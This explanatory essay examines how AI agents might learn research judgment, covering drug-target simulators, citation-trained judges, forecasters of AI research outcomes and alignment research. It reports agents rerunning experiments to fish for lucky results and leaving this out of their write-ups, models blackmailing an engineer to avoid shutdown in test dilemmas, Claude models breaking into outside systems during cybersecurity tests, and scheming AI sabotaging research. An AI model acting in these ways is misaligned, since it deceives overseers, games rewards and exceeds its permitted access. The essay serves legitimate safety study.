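Other mistakes were more basic. Three of the weaker models together nominated 25 proteins after their own knockdowns of those proteins had shown no effect. In the one world with no drivers, agents nominated at least one protein in 16 of 27 episodes, partly because the instructions for every world said that a small number of proteins caused the disease.

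### What training on the score might teach

Margolis and colleagues tested agents but did not train any. They present DrugTargetWorld as a place to train AI scientists, and it could serve as one, but nobody has yet shown that practice in it raises an agent's score there or on real data.

Training would at least be practical. Opus 5 finished its 60 episodes in about five and a half hours, at about $4 per episode. Telling a 15% success rate from a 10% one takes 680 results per chooser, which would cost less than $3,000 at that price.

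The score depends only on the agent's final answers, not on how it reached them. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each scored 75 in an episode where they picked the drivers by simple correlation and gave every protein the same label for some of the other answers. Lucky guesses like these tend to average out over thousands of worlds. A shortcut that works in every simulated world and nowhere else is a bigger worry, because training would reward it consistently.

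This has already misled researchers who test methods for finding causes in data. In many of their simulations, each variable is the sum of its causes plus some noise, so variables further down the causal chain tend to vary more. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that this unintended pattern could explain why some well-regarded algorithms performed so well, and that a simple baseline did just as well. When they rescaled the variables to vary equally, the same algorithms no longer found the right causes.

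DrugTargetWorld also has clues, some of which Margolis and colleagues point out. A knockdown returns exactly zero for every harmless protein except the surrogate, which wouldn't happen in a real experiment. An agent trained there would learn that a single experiment is conclusive, when even a real trial often isn't. The knockdown also resembles a perfect clinical trial for $400,000, so a spending strategy that works in the simulator may be useless to a company that can't buy such a trial.

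An agent could also learn how the simulated worlds are built. Each one in the evaluation had exactly one harmful surrogate, and the misleading proteins came from a short list. Real data can mislead in ways the simulator leaves out. For instance, a simulated drug that lowers a protein never has side effects of its own, so the agent would have no reason to suspect a problem like the rise in blood pressure that torcetrapib caused.

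The anonymous labels keep the agent from recalling known targets, but they also keep it from learning that some kinds of protein make better targets than others, so it would have to acquire judgment about the biology elsewhere. At most, the agent could learn how to handle evidence: how to measure a disease, when to distrust a correlation, and which uncertainty is worth resolving. Those are important parts of research taste, and the best agents were weak at several of them.

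### Evidence from other training environments

Agents improve when researchers train them in artificial scientific environments. In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to use laboratory software and search scientific papers. Before training, the model solved 1% of questions about assembling pieces of DNA. It learned first from a larger model's correct solutions and then from its own successful attempts. The trained model reached 89% on new questions when the researchers took its most common answer from hundreds of attempts. On questions about the scientific literature, training raised its accuracy from 30% to 72%.

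But the new DNA questions were of the same kind as the practice questions, and the model still did worse on them. It also came to use shorter, less varied sequences of steps, which is efficient for textbook questions but could hinder a search for something nobody has found. Narayanan and colleagues say the real test is whether such agents make new discoveries.

The most encouraging evidence on transfer comes from medicine. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases. Another language model played the patients, some of whom concealed medicines or resisted advice, and a third model graded each consultation. The trained agent also improved on cancer cases written by clinicians, although it had not trained on that specialty. In a separate blind comparison, doctors preferred the trained agent to the original in 87.6%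 of 97 consultations.

The skills therefore carried over to new diseases and new graders, but Liévin and colleagues have yet to test the trained agent with real patients. Their simulation was also easier to make realistic than DrugTargetWorld, because doctors already know which symptoms go with a heart attack and can write cases from that knowledge. Nobody knows all the causes of heart failure, so Margolis and colleagues had to invent the causes and the size of their effects. They based the simulated people's ages, scan measurements and patterns of genetic variation on summaries of a real study.

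Perhaps a simulator needs variety more than accuracy. Robots have learned useful skills in crude simulators whose physics changed from one attempt to the next, so that the real world was just one more variation. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to causal inference. They trained a network on data from many different invented causal structures, and it learned to estimate the effects of interventions without being given the structure that had produced the data. However, the reported tests also used synthetic data. Transfer to the real world is also harder to check for research taste than for robots, because a robot can be tested in a real room within minutes, while feedback on research taste may take a decade.

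Another option is to use rewards from real experiments. *PertMind* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict the measured results of disturbing cells. The model also got better at a task it had not trained on, identifying what had caused a change in a cell. Measured data contain whatever confusions nature and the laboratory produce, including ones nobody has thought of. But the measurements cover only cells, so they can't be used to reward a model for knowing which changes help a patient. The rbio1 model, described in the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), is a compromise. Its developers took rewards from virtual cell models, which predict how cells respond, so they could score experiments that nobody had run. A language model trained this way may also learn the virtual cell models' mistakes.

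### How to test whether the skill carries over

Researchers could run a first test without real data. They would train an agent in worlds that lack one of the planted confusions, such as the variant that affects the disease directly, and then test it in worlds that have it. If the agent did no better there than before training, it probably learned to check only for the confusions it had trained on, and the training would be less likely to help in real biology.

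Margolis and colleagues propose two tests on real biobanks. The first borrows a method from the Kepler space telescope, whose scientists added artificial planet signals to real data to see how many their software would recover. Researchers would implant known effects of proteins into real biobank data, along with misleading proteins, and ask the agent to find the real causes. They would give the same task to the original model and to a copy given the same amount of training in ordinary data analysis, to see whether the agent's training had helped. If the original model found 64% of the implanted effects and the trained agent found 74%, testing each on about 330 effects would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The test would include the messiness of real data, but people would still have designed the effects.

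The second test would use real data. The agent would look for causal relationships that scientists had confirmed by experiment only after the model's training cutoff. It couldn't have memorised these relationships, and nobody would have designed them. But they would be the ones scientists had chosen to study, and most of the confirmation would probably come from experiments on cells and animals, not patients.

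Finished drug trials could make the test more realistic. Researchers could hide the protein names in a real biobank and ask the agent to rank targets whose drugs have since succeeded or failed. The agent might still recognise a famous gene from its pattern of variants, and some participants would already be taking the successful drugs, which could reveal the answer.

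## Training on citations and on experiments with quick results

Feedback from real research is less exact than feedback from a simulation of invented biology, but some of it arrives long before a drug trial would end. Scientists start citing a useful paper within months, and in some fields, including AI research, an experiment takes days or weeks. Researchers have trained language models directly on both kinds of feedback and report that the models acquired something like taste. None of this work involved drug research, so it helps with choosing drug targets only if citations reward the right qualities, or if judgment learned in a field with quick results carries over to one with slow results.

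### Teaching a model to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. They started with 2.1 million papers that scientists posted online through 2024, and paired those from the same narrow field and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count. That left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

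They then trained several models, which they call Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper in each pair from the titles, abstracts and dates. Each model reasons through every pair eight times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The citation counts already exist, so a program can score every answer immediately.

The judge then provides the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes a follow-up. The thinker writes several proposals, the judge compares each with all the others, and

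reward for a proposal = number of other proposals it beats ÷ number of other proposals

Eight proposals take 28 comparisons. Nobody has to run an experiment or wait for anyone to cite the result.

Models that compare two texts often favour whichever comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge picked the more cited paper both times. Under this rule,

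score = share of pairs with the same answer both times × share of those answers that are right

A model that picks at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores zero. But a model that picks consistently, with no ability to tell which paper is better, scores 50%, so a rise from 5% to 50% may only mean that training made the model's choices more consistent. The table shows results for the larger of the two main judges, which has 30 billion parameters.

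| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in all fields, after training only on computer science | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Citations, biology papers from another website | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, an AI conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
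| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

These scores are well above 50%, so the judge learned something about citations. Training also raised the score from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from the last four months of 2025, which came out after the original model's release, so the judge wasn't just remembering citations.

The judgment carried over less well between fields than between years. Training on computer science alone raised the score in physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when the training pairs included physics. Some of that gap may be due to having less data, since the computer science pairs were about a tenth of the total. In biology, the field closest to drug discovery, the gain of 5.6 points amounts to nine pairs.

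The peer-review result is less impressive than it looks because Tong and colleagues used only papers in the top and bottom tenth of reviewers' scores, and the typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. A judge that can tell an excellent paper from a terrible one may still be little help with close calls, where people most need help.

Training may also add little to the strongest models. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the papers through 2024 without this training, about the same as the trained judge. However, its training data may have included those papers and information about their later reputations.

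### Whether citations measure taste

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and impact as a paper's expected total citations. By that definition the judge has some taste. But choosing well before the work is done is a different skill, because the judge reads abstracts of finished papers, which usually include the results. The pairs also leave out every project that failed so badly that nobody wrote it up.

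One objection to training on citations is that they follow fashion. In one of the published examples, the judge compares a paper on a training algorithm with one on generating synthetic data. It considers how general each topic is and how quickly methods for synthetic data go out of date, and it correctly picks the algorithm paper. This reasoning is sensible for predicting citations but has little to do with whether either method works. The judge was also slightly better at predicting online attention than citations. Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that its judgment generalises, but a judge that had learned what attracts attention would produce the same result.

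Citations also take time to accumulate, though less time than a drug takes to develop. Tong and colleagues counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest had been out for about 19 months and the newest for about seven. A paper that the field took five years to appreciate would count as a loser. They acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling how citations grow over time.

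The most serious problem for drug discovery is that a citation doesn't show that a claim was true. Scientists cite papers to build on them, to criticise them, or because everyone else in the field does. Dozens of papers had reported that treatments prolonged the lives of ALS mice, but when researchers carefully retested eight of the drugs, none had that effect. A judge trained on those papers' citations could have become very good at recognising a promising ALS paper without learning that the effects were noise. The refutation might not have corrected the judge, because refuting a paper also adds to its citations.

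Tong and colleagues reply by appealing to David Hume, who thought that people's preferences differ but that well-qualified critics, taken together, can still set a standard. On this view, citations are the long-run verdict of the people best able to assess research. Tong and colleagues also offer evidence that the judge doesn't rely only on famous authors or popular subjects. When they compared papers linked to the same professor, or papers on very similar topics, training still improved the scores of both main judges by 8 to 12 points.

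The empirical reply refutes the crudest versions of the fashion objection. The philosophical reply is stronger in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, so their collective judgment is good evidence of whether the proof is right. But even the best-qualified readers of a paper on a new Alzheimer's drug target can't tell from it whether blocking the target will help patients, and their judgment may mostly reflect what the field already believes. If so, a model trained on their citations would favour the same crowded targets as a model trained on companies' decisions.

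The results for the idea generator depend even more on opinion. Three other language models voted on which idea would get more citations, and by majority vote the larger version of the trained generator beat the original model in 81.5% of comparisons. When Tong and colleagues instead used a judge during training that had not been trained on citation data, the generator still won 73.0%. So about three quarters of its lead over an even split came from learning to match a language model's preferences without citation data. Nobody has carried out any of the ideas, as Tong and colleagues point out, so it's also unclear whether the extra votes correspond to better research.

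### Researchers who disagree

A community verdict also hides real differences between good researchers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum algorithms researchers to compare pairs of research proposals. Some had opposite preferences about the same pair, especially when each proposal was stronger on a different criterion, such as novelty or generality.

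Their system scores every proposal on six criteria and then learns how each researcher trades them off:

preference for A over B = sum over criteria of (researcher's weight × difference in scores) + adjustments for special cases

It starts from weights that fit the community and adapts them to each researcher using only 15 comparisons. The adapted weights capture what a researcher likes, but the researcher may be wrong. Disagreement among researchers is still worth keeping when nobody knows which approach will work, because a field that follows one average opinion will put all its effort into the same few ideas.

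Fan and colleagues also use later evidence to improve how a model judges proposals. A "student" model judges a proposal using only information available when it was written. A "teacher" model receives the later outcome, identifies why the student misjudged the proposal, and rewrites the student's scoring guide. For example, if the student gave a high novelty score based only on the proposal's own claims, the new guide might require support from the literature. A screening step rejects any revision that reveals the outcome, and the system keeps a revision only if it improves judgments on other proposals.

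This could suit old drug projects, because a few general lessons from a failed trial may be more useful than the label "failed". The delay would remain, since the teacher needs hindsight. The student would also keep anything it had already learned about the projects. Fan and colleagues say they can't control what their models learned about the proposals in earlier training.

### Predicting which AI idea will work

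AI researchers can often find out within weeks whether an idea works by testing it on a benchmark, a standard set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used such results to train a model directly on whether ideas had succeeded.

The researchers took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. Both methods came from the same paper, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. Another model summarised each idea without its results. This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of the base model, GPT-4.1,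 ended.

The system also looks up related work before it answers. It writes a search query, retrieves up to 15 papers from before the cutoff, summarises them, discards the irrelevant ones, and decides whether to search again. On a sample of 600 pairs, searching helped an untrained GPT-4.1 only when it was given summaries of full papers. It scored 42.0% without searching, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with the full-paper summaries.

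With search and training, the system scored 77% on the full test set, under the same rule of asking in both orders. Without training it scored 51.4%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained score as no better than guessing, but that is only true if the model's answers never changed with the order. For example, if it gave the same answer in both orders for 80% of the pairs, 64% of those answers were right. Training may therefore have improved consistency as well as judgment.

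Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs in their own areas, with five people on each pair.

| Forecaster | Right, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic, picked after seeing the results | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained system | 29 (64.4%) |

The experts answered each pair only once, so the system faced a stricter test. But 45 pairs is a small sample. If the experts' majority vote and the system were equally good, a gap of seven pairs or more would appear by chance about 13% of the time. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend choosing their own project.

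The most realistic test used 35 unpublished ideas, about half of them generated by AI, which had taken other researchers an average of 103 hours each to carry out. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing baseline method and excluded ties. The system picked the better method in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs (63.6%). This is encouraging, but someone guessing at random once per pair would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

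These percentages are easier to compare with drug research if we convert them to ρ, the predictive validity of a proxy. In the model where scores and true values follow bell curves,

chance of picking the better of two random candidates = ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

An accuracy of 77% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75, and 63.6% to about 0.41. Genetic support for a drug target, one of the best early signals, has a ρ of about 0.3. The comparison is rough because the pairs of AI ideas weren't random. Still, a model with a ρ of even 0.4 for drug targets would be very valuable.

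Papers usually report that their own new method beat the old ones, so a model could do well just by spotting which idea was new. To make this harder, Wen and colleagues removed the dates and took descriptions of older methods from the original papers, so that the descriptions wouldn't make them look weak. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't sway it towards that idea. It did somewhat favour complicated and specialised ideas, and when the losing idea was the more complicated or specialised one, it was right only about 61% of the time.

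How well the training worked also seems to have depended on what the model already knew. Training on the same 6,000 pairs raised GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, using only the attempts that had reached the right answer, left it at 48%. The successful version was trained only on labels and gives no reasons for its answers.

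### Smaller models and a harder kind of transfer

The 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried to teach the same skill to much smaller models. It used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks, and each question named a specific benchmark. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 25% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. That is impressive for a model that can run on a single graphics card. However, the main test wasn't really a forecast, because the researchers drew the training and test ideas from the same years.

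Two further tests were harder. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best small model scored 67.5%, about ten points below their own trained system. Consistency alone can't produce that score, so the small model had learned something that also worked on data collected by other people.

The other test had 705 pairs from outside language tasks, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The best trained model scored 49.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model and 46.0% for GPT-5. This is very little evidence that judgment carried over, even from one branch of AI research to another. The follow-up treats it as evidence of transfer because coin-flipping would score 25%, but a model that had only learned to pick the same idea in both orders could score 50% without knowing anything about the ideas. On the language tasks, the trained models did become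 consistent on more than 85% of pairs.

The researchers also trained some versions to explain their choices. One version stopped reasoning and gave only an answer. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences until the response was long enough to avoid the penalty. The version with the best scores on both harder tests often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. People using such a model to choose drug targets couldn't rely on its stated reasons to judge whether to trust it.

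### Agents that have to do the research themselves

All of these models choose between ideas that someone else has described. A researcher also has to come up with ideas, decide what evidence would settle a question, and recognise when an approach is failing. Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI agents are still poor at these tasks, even when results come back within hours.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

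Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments so that lucky variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described this in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. This is a problem for training on quick experiments, because a reward based on the reported result would encourage this behaviour.

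Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still fell short. Fable 5.1 found or remembered the right idea and started to build the human method, but abandoned it after several quick experiments gave negative results.

Matching a successful paper is a demanding standard. Epoch chose the human method because it had worked, and many good researchers with the same budget would also have failed to find it. The test covers only one discovery, so it can't show how often agents would succeed across a field.

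The second study used questions that nobody had published answers to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

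The agents' first ideas were good. Both reviewers said the hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. Their mistake was to test the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and give up on them when the results were negative. They had started with their most ambitious idea and worked down, so they were left with the weakest. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

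One of the reviewers called the agent's jump from a few failed attempts to a general negative conclusion "a huge leap". This is a failure of taste that the tests with pairs of ideas don't measure. Suppose a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time. An agent that drops every idea after one negative result will throw away 70% of its good ideas, however well it chose them.

In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use models' judgments to train them to do research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

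*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) has a sample of only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Two members of the team also say that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, and the team published the reviews so that others can check them.

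Neither study contradicts the results on predicting which idea will work, because none of the agents had the special training that Wen and colleagues used. Models also did much better on the CUSP forecasting test when they chose an approach from a list than when they had to propose one. An obvious next step is to give a research agent a trained predictor to consult before it abandons an idea. The predictor could also provide the reward for training a model to generate ideas, as Wen and colleagues suggest, but that model would then learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

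### What might carry over to slow fields

The success with AI ideas depended on conditions that drug research mostly lacks. Wen and colleagues could find thousands of pairs of methods tested on the same problems in the same paper. Two drugs for the same disease usually differ in their doses, patients and year of testing, and a drug can fail even though its target was right. A developer can also collect more pairs of AI ideas every few months, which isn't possible for drug targets.

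The weak result with GPT-3.5 suggests a further limit. If training mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows, it will help most where the relevant facts are already in the literature. A new AI method often recombines parts that others have tested many times. But for a truly new drug target, the literature doesn't include the most important fact, which is what happens in patients when a drug acts on it.

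Some habits should be useful in both fast and slow fields, such as distrusting a complicated idea that merely sounds clever, or asking whether an experiment was large enough to detect the effect. But an agent trained in a fast field can also learn habits that are wrong for a slow one. When the next experiment takes an afternoon, it makes sense to try many ideas and drop each at the first sign of trouble. A drug company that did this would lose years of work every time it dropped a good target. An agent that learned only from quick experiments would also have little reason to think hard before each one, which is what choosing a drug target requires.

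To test how much carries over, researchers could show a model pairs of drug projects for the same disease and ask which one succeeded in Phase II, both before and after training it on fast results. It would take about 200 pairs to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. Showing that the training had raised accuracy from 55% to 60% would take about 1,500 pairs for each version of the model, or fewer if both versions judged the same pairs. The test would also need projects whose results the models couldn't remember, which rules out most old ones.

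Increasing the delay gradually would be more practical. A model trained on AI experiments could first predict the results of cell experiments that take weeks, then mouse studies that take months, and then early patient trials that take a year or two. At each stage, the researchers would compare it with an untrained copy. If its advantage shrank steadily as the experiments got slower and moved closer to patients, they could estimate how much would be left for a ten-year decision. If the advantage disappeared by the mouse studies, drug companies would have little reason to expect better targets from a model trained this way.

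## When success in alignment research can be observed

Alignment researchers can often find out within days whether a training method changes how a present-day model behaves. But many of them also want methods that will work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, and nobody has built one to test them on. Unlike a drug company, which learns after about ten years whether it chose well, these researchers don't know how long they will wait, and they may not be able to try again if their methods fail.

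### The two fields compared

| | Drug targets | Alignment of today's models | Alignment of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Whether patients improve | Whether the model behaves as intended in real use | Whether the system behaves as intended when people can't check its work |
| Wait for the outcome | About ten years | Often days to months | Unknown |
| Completed cases | Thousands of projects | Every model released so far | None |
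| Chance to fail and try again | Yes, at great cost | Usually | Perhaps not |
| Proxies checked against the outcome | A few, such as genetic support and LDL cholesterol | Some, mostly informally | None |

The lack of finished cases is a bigger problem than the delay. Researchers could measure how much genetic support helps drug projects because thousands of those projects had finished. No finished case exists for superintelligence, so nobody can calculate the predictive validity of any alignment test for it. Researchers could measure how well a test predicts the behaviour of today's models and assume that the same relationship will hold for far more capable ones, but a similar assumption failed a statistical test even for job training in different parts of California.

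The two fields also need very different success rates. A drug company can do well when nine of its ten projects fail, because one good drug pays for the rest. A developer that releases a superintelligence needs that particular system to be safe. Even if developers built ten of them and all ten behaved well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate was below 1%.

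After torcetrapib failed, researchers could still test a second drug against the same target. Alignment researchers might not get a second attempt, because a superintelligence that escaped human control might prevent people from correcting it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that developers may therefore have to "one-shot" alignment, or get it right on the first try. They would need a training process they could trust in advance, even though they couldn't reliably check the result. Less capable systems might fail first and give some warning, but the worst failure would be of no use for training research taste.

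### Where alignment researchers have the advantage

Alignment researchers working on today's models have better feedback than medical researchers in almost every respect. A developer can copy a model, train each copy on different data, give all of them the same test a thousand times, and look inside them for the cause of any difference. If none behaves well, the developer can start again the next day, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to the starting point and try a different drug.

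Researchers can also deliberately make models misaligned to study them, and Hubinger recommends wider use of these "model organisms". Because the researchers built in the fault, they know whether a method has found or fixed it. This is similar to planting the causes of disease in a simulated population, except that the fault is in a real neural network. As with the simulations, natural faults may differ from planted ones.

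Real failures also leave unusually full records, more complete than any record of what a drug does inside a patient. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same three incidents and a fourth that the company had identified in the meantime, but nothing else as serious.

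Even so, the fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. The cause was also hard to isolate, as it often is when a drug fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. This connection between a warning sign in a model and a later real-world failure is encouraging. But calculating how well such warnings predict failures would also require counting the warnings that weren't followed by a failure.

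Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and expects developers to be able to fix the kinds of misbehaviour they can easily detect. The failures so far have been fairly obvious, and models have often written out their bad reasoning where anyone could read it. Hubinger worries that more capable models will do work too complex for people to judge and will be better at hiding their faults. If so, researchers' current success shows how well they do with good feedback, which they may lose when they most need it.

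### A better test score without better behaviour

Experiments at Anthropic show how an alignment proxy can fail even when feedback is quick. The company had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and some models blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, measuring how often the model misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

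They first tried the obvious method, training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. They then tried less direct examples, in which a user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

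| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour and better reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods have equally good test scores. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. An AI researcher rewarded only for the test score would have earned the same reward for either method, and would have had no reason to look for the one that also improved behaviour in the audits.

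Something similar seems to have happened in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data so similar to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

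Other indirect methods also worked. Anthropic has a written "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave. Training on documents about it, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. A method that works on one model may therefore teach another model something different.

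The audits are proxies too, and a model that does well on them may still behave badly in other situations. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models become more capable. Still, they could discover the weakness of their first method by running another set of tests, whereas drug researchers needed about ten years to find out what was wrong with raising HDL cholesterol.

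Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Jack Lindsey (2026), gave a less encouraging overall assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since some methods can carry over even if most don't, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that researchers can't assume a method will carry over until they have tested it.

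Lindsey also reports that some of the feedback is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may partly make up for this. Hubinger points out that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test while still thinking about the fact that it is acting.

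### Using checkable research to reach the rest

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes using the fast part of the field to make progress on the slow part. If AI speeds up capabilities research while people still do the alignment research, alignment will probably fall behind. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, because a weaker system would be enough. Many copies of that system, working quickly, could then help align a superintelligence.

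To automate a task, developers have to be able to tell when AI has done it well, so Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people can check them. Researchers can use experiments to check a claim that a training method makes models more honest. Sometimes the result is a single number, but more often they have to interpret it, as biologists do. They can check mathematical claims with formal methods, which have a good record, although a proof about an AI system is only as reliable as its assumptions about that system. Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual research, which includes describing how future systems might go wrong and judging whether the overall argument for a system's safety is sound. People can only check it by thinking and arguing about it, and philosophers and futurists have a much worse record of reaching agreement than biologists.

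Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be checked, not by how much insight it takes. Einstein needed a great conceptual leap to develop relativity, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments.

Carlsmith expects AI to take over the checkable research first, partly because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in biology and software. The automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on evaluation itself. For example, they could test whether people judge difficult work better when AI breaks it into small parts, or when two AIs argue opposite sides. They could also study when a model that behaves well on checkable tasks behaves well on others, and use interpretability to look for signs that it is misleading people. Developers would then use the best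 of these methods to evaluate conceptual research.

Training on questions with known answers works only if the lessons carry over to questions without them. Carlsmith hopes they will but does not treat this as established. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over and another didn't. They could tell the two apart only because they had a second test, which may not exist for conceptual research.

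Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a good automated researcher without first making a major conceptual advance that nobody can check. If they need such an advance first, and it is too difficult for people to make, the plan becomes circular, because they would need trustworthy AI to help them build trustworthy AI.

Carlsmith also worries about ordinary failures of evaluation. An AI researcher might cheat on its tests, tell reviewers what they want to hear, or produce work that reviewers don't know how to judge. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so developers who want AI to match the best experts would first have to decide who they are. The field is also young and has few good examples to train on.

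### AI that does not try to help

All this assumes that the AI is trying to do what people want. A scheming AI, in Carlsmith's sense, would pretend to cooperate while seeking power. It might put subtle errors into its research or do worse work than it could. Drug research has no real counterpart to this deliberate sabotage, even though researchers may understand a protein badly.

Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research despite this risk. Developers might use AI that doesn't scheme, perhaps because it works on limited tasks and has no long-term goals. They might detect and prevent scheming in systems that would otherwise scheme. As a temporary and much more dangerous option, they might use a system that could be scheming, but only for research they can check thoroughly. Checkable research has a big advantage because repeating an experiment can expose a false result whatever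 the researcher's motives.

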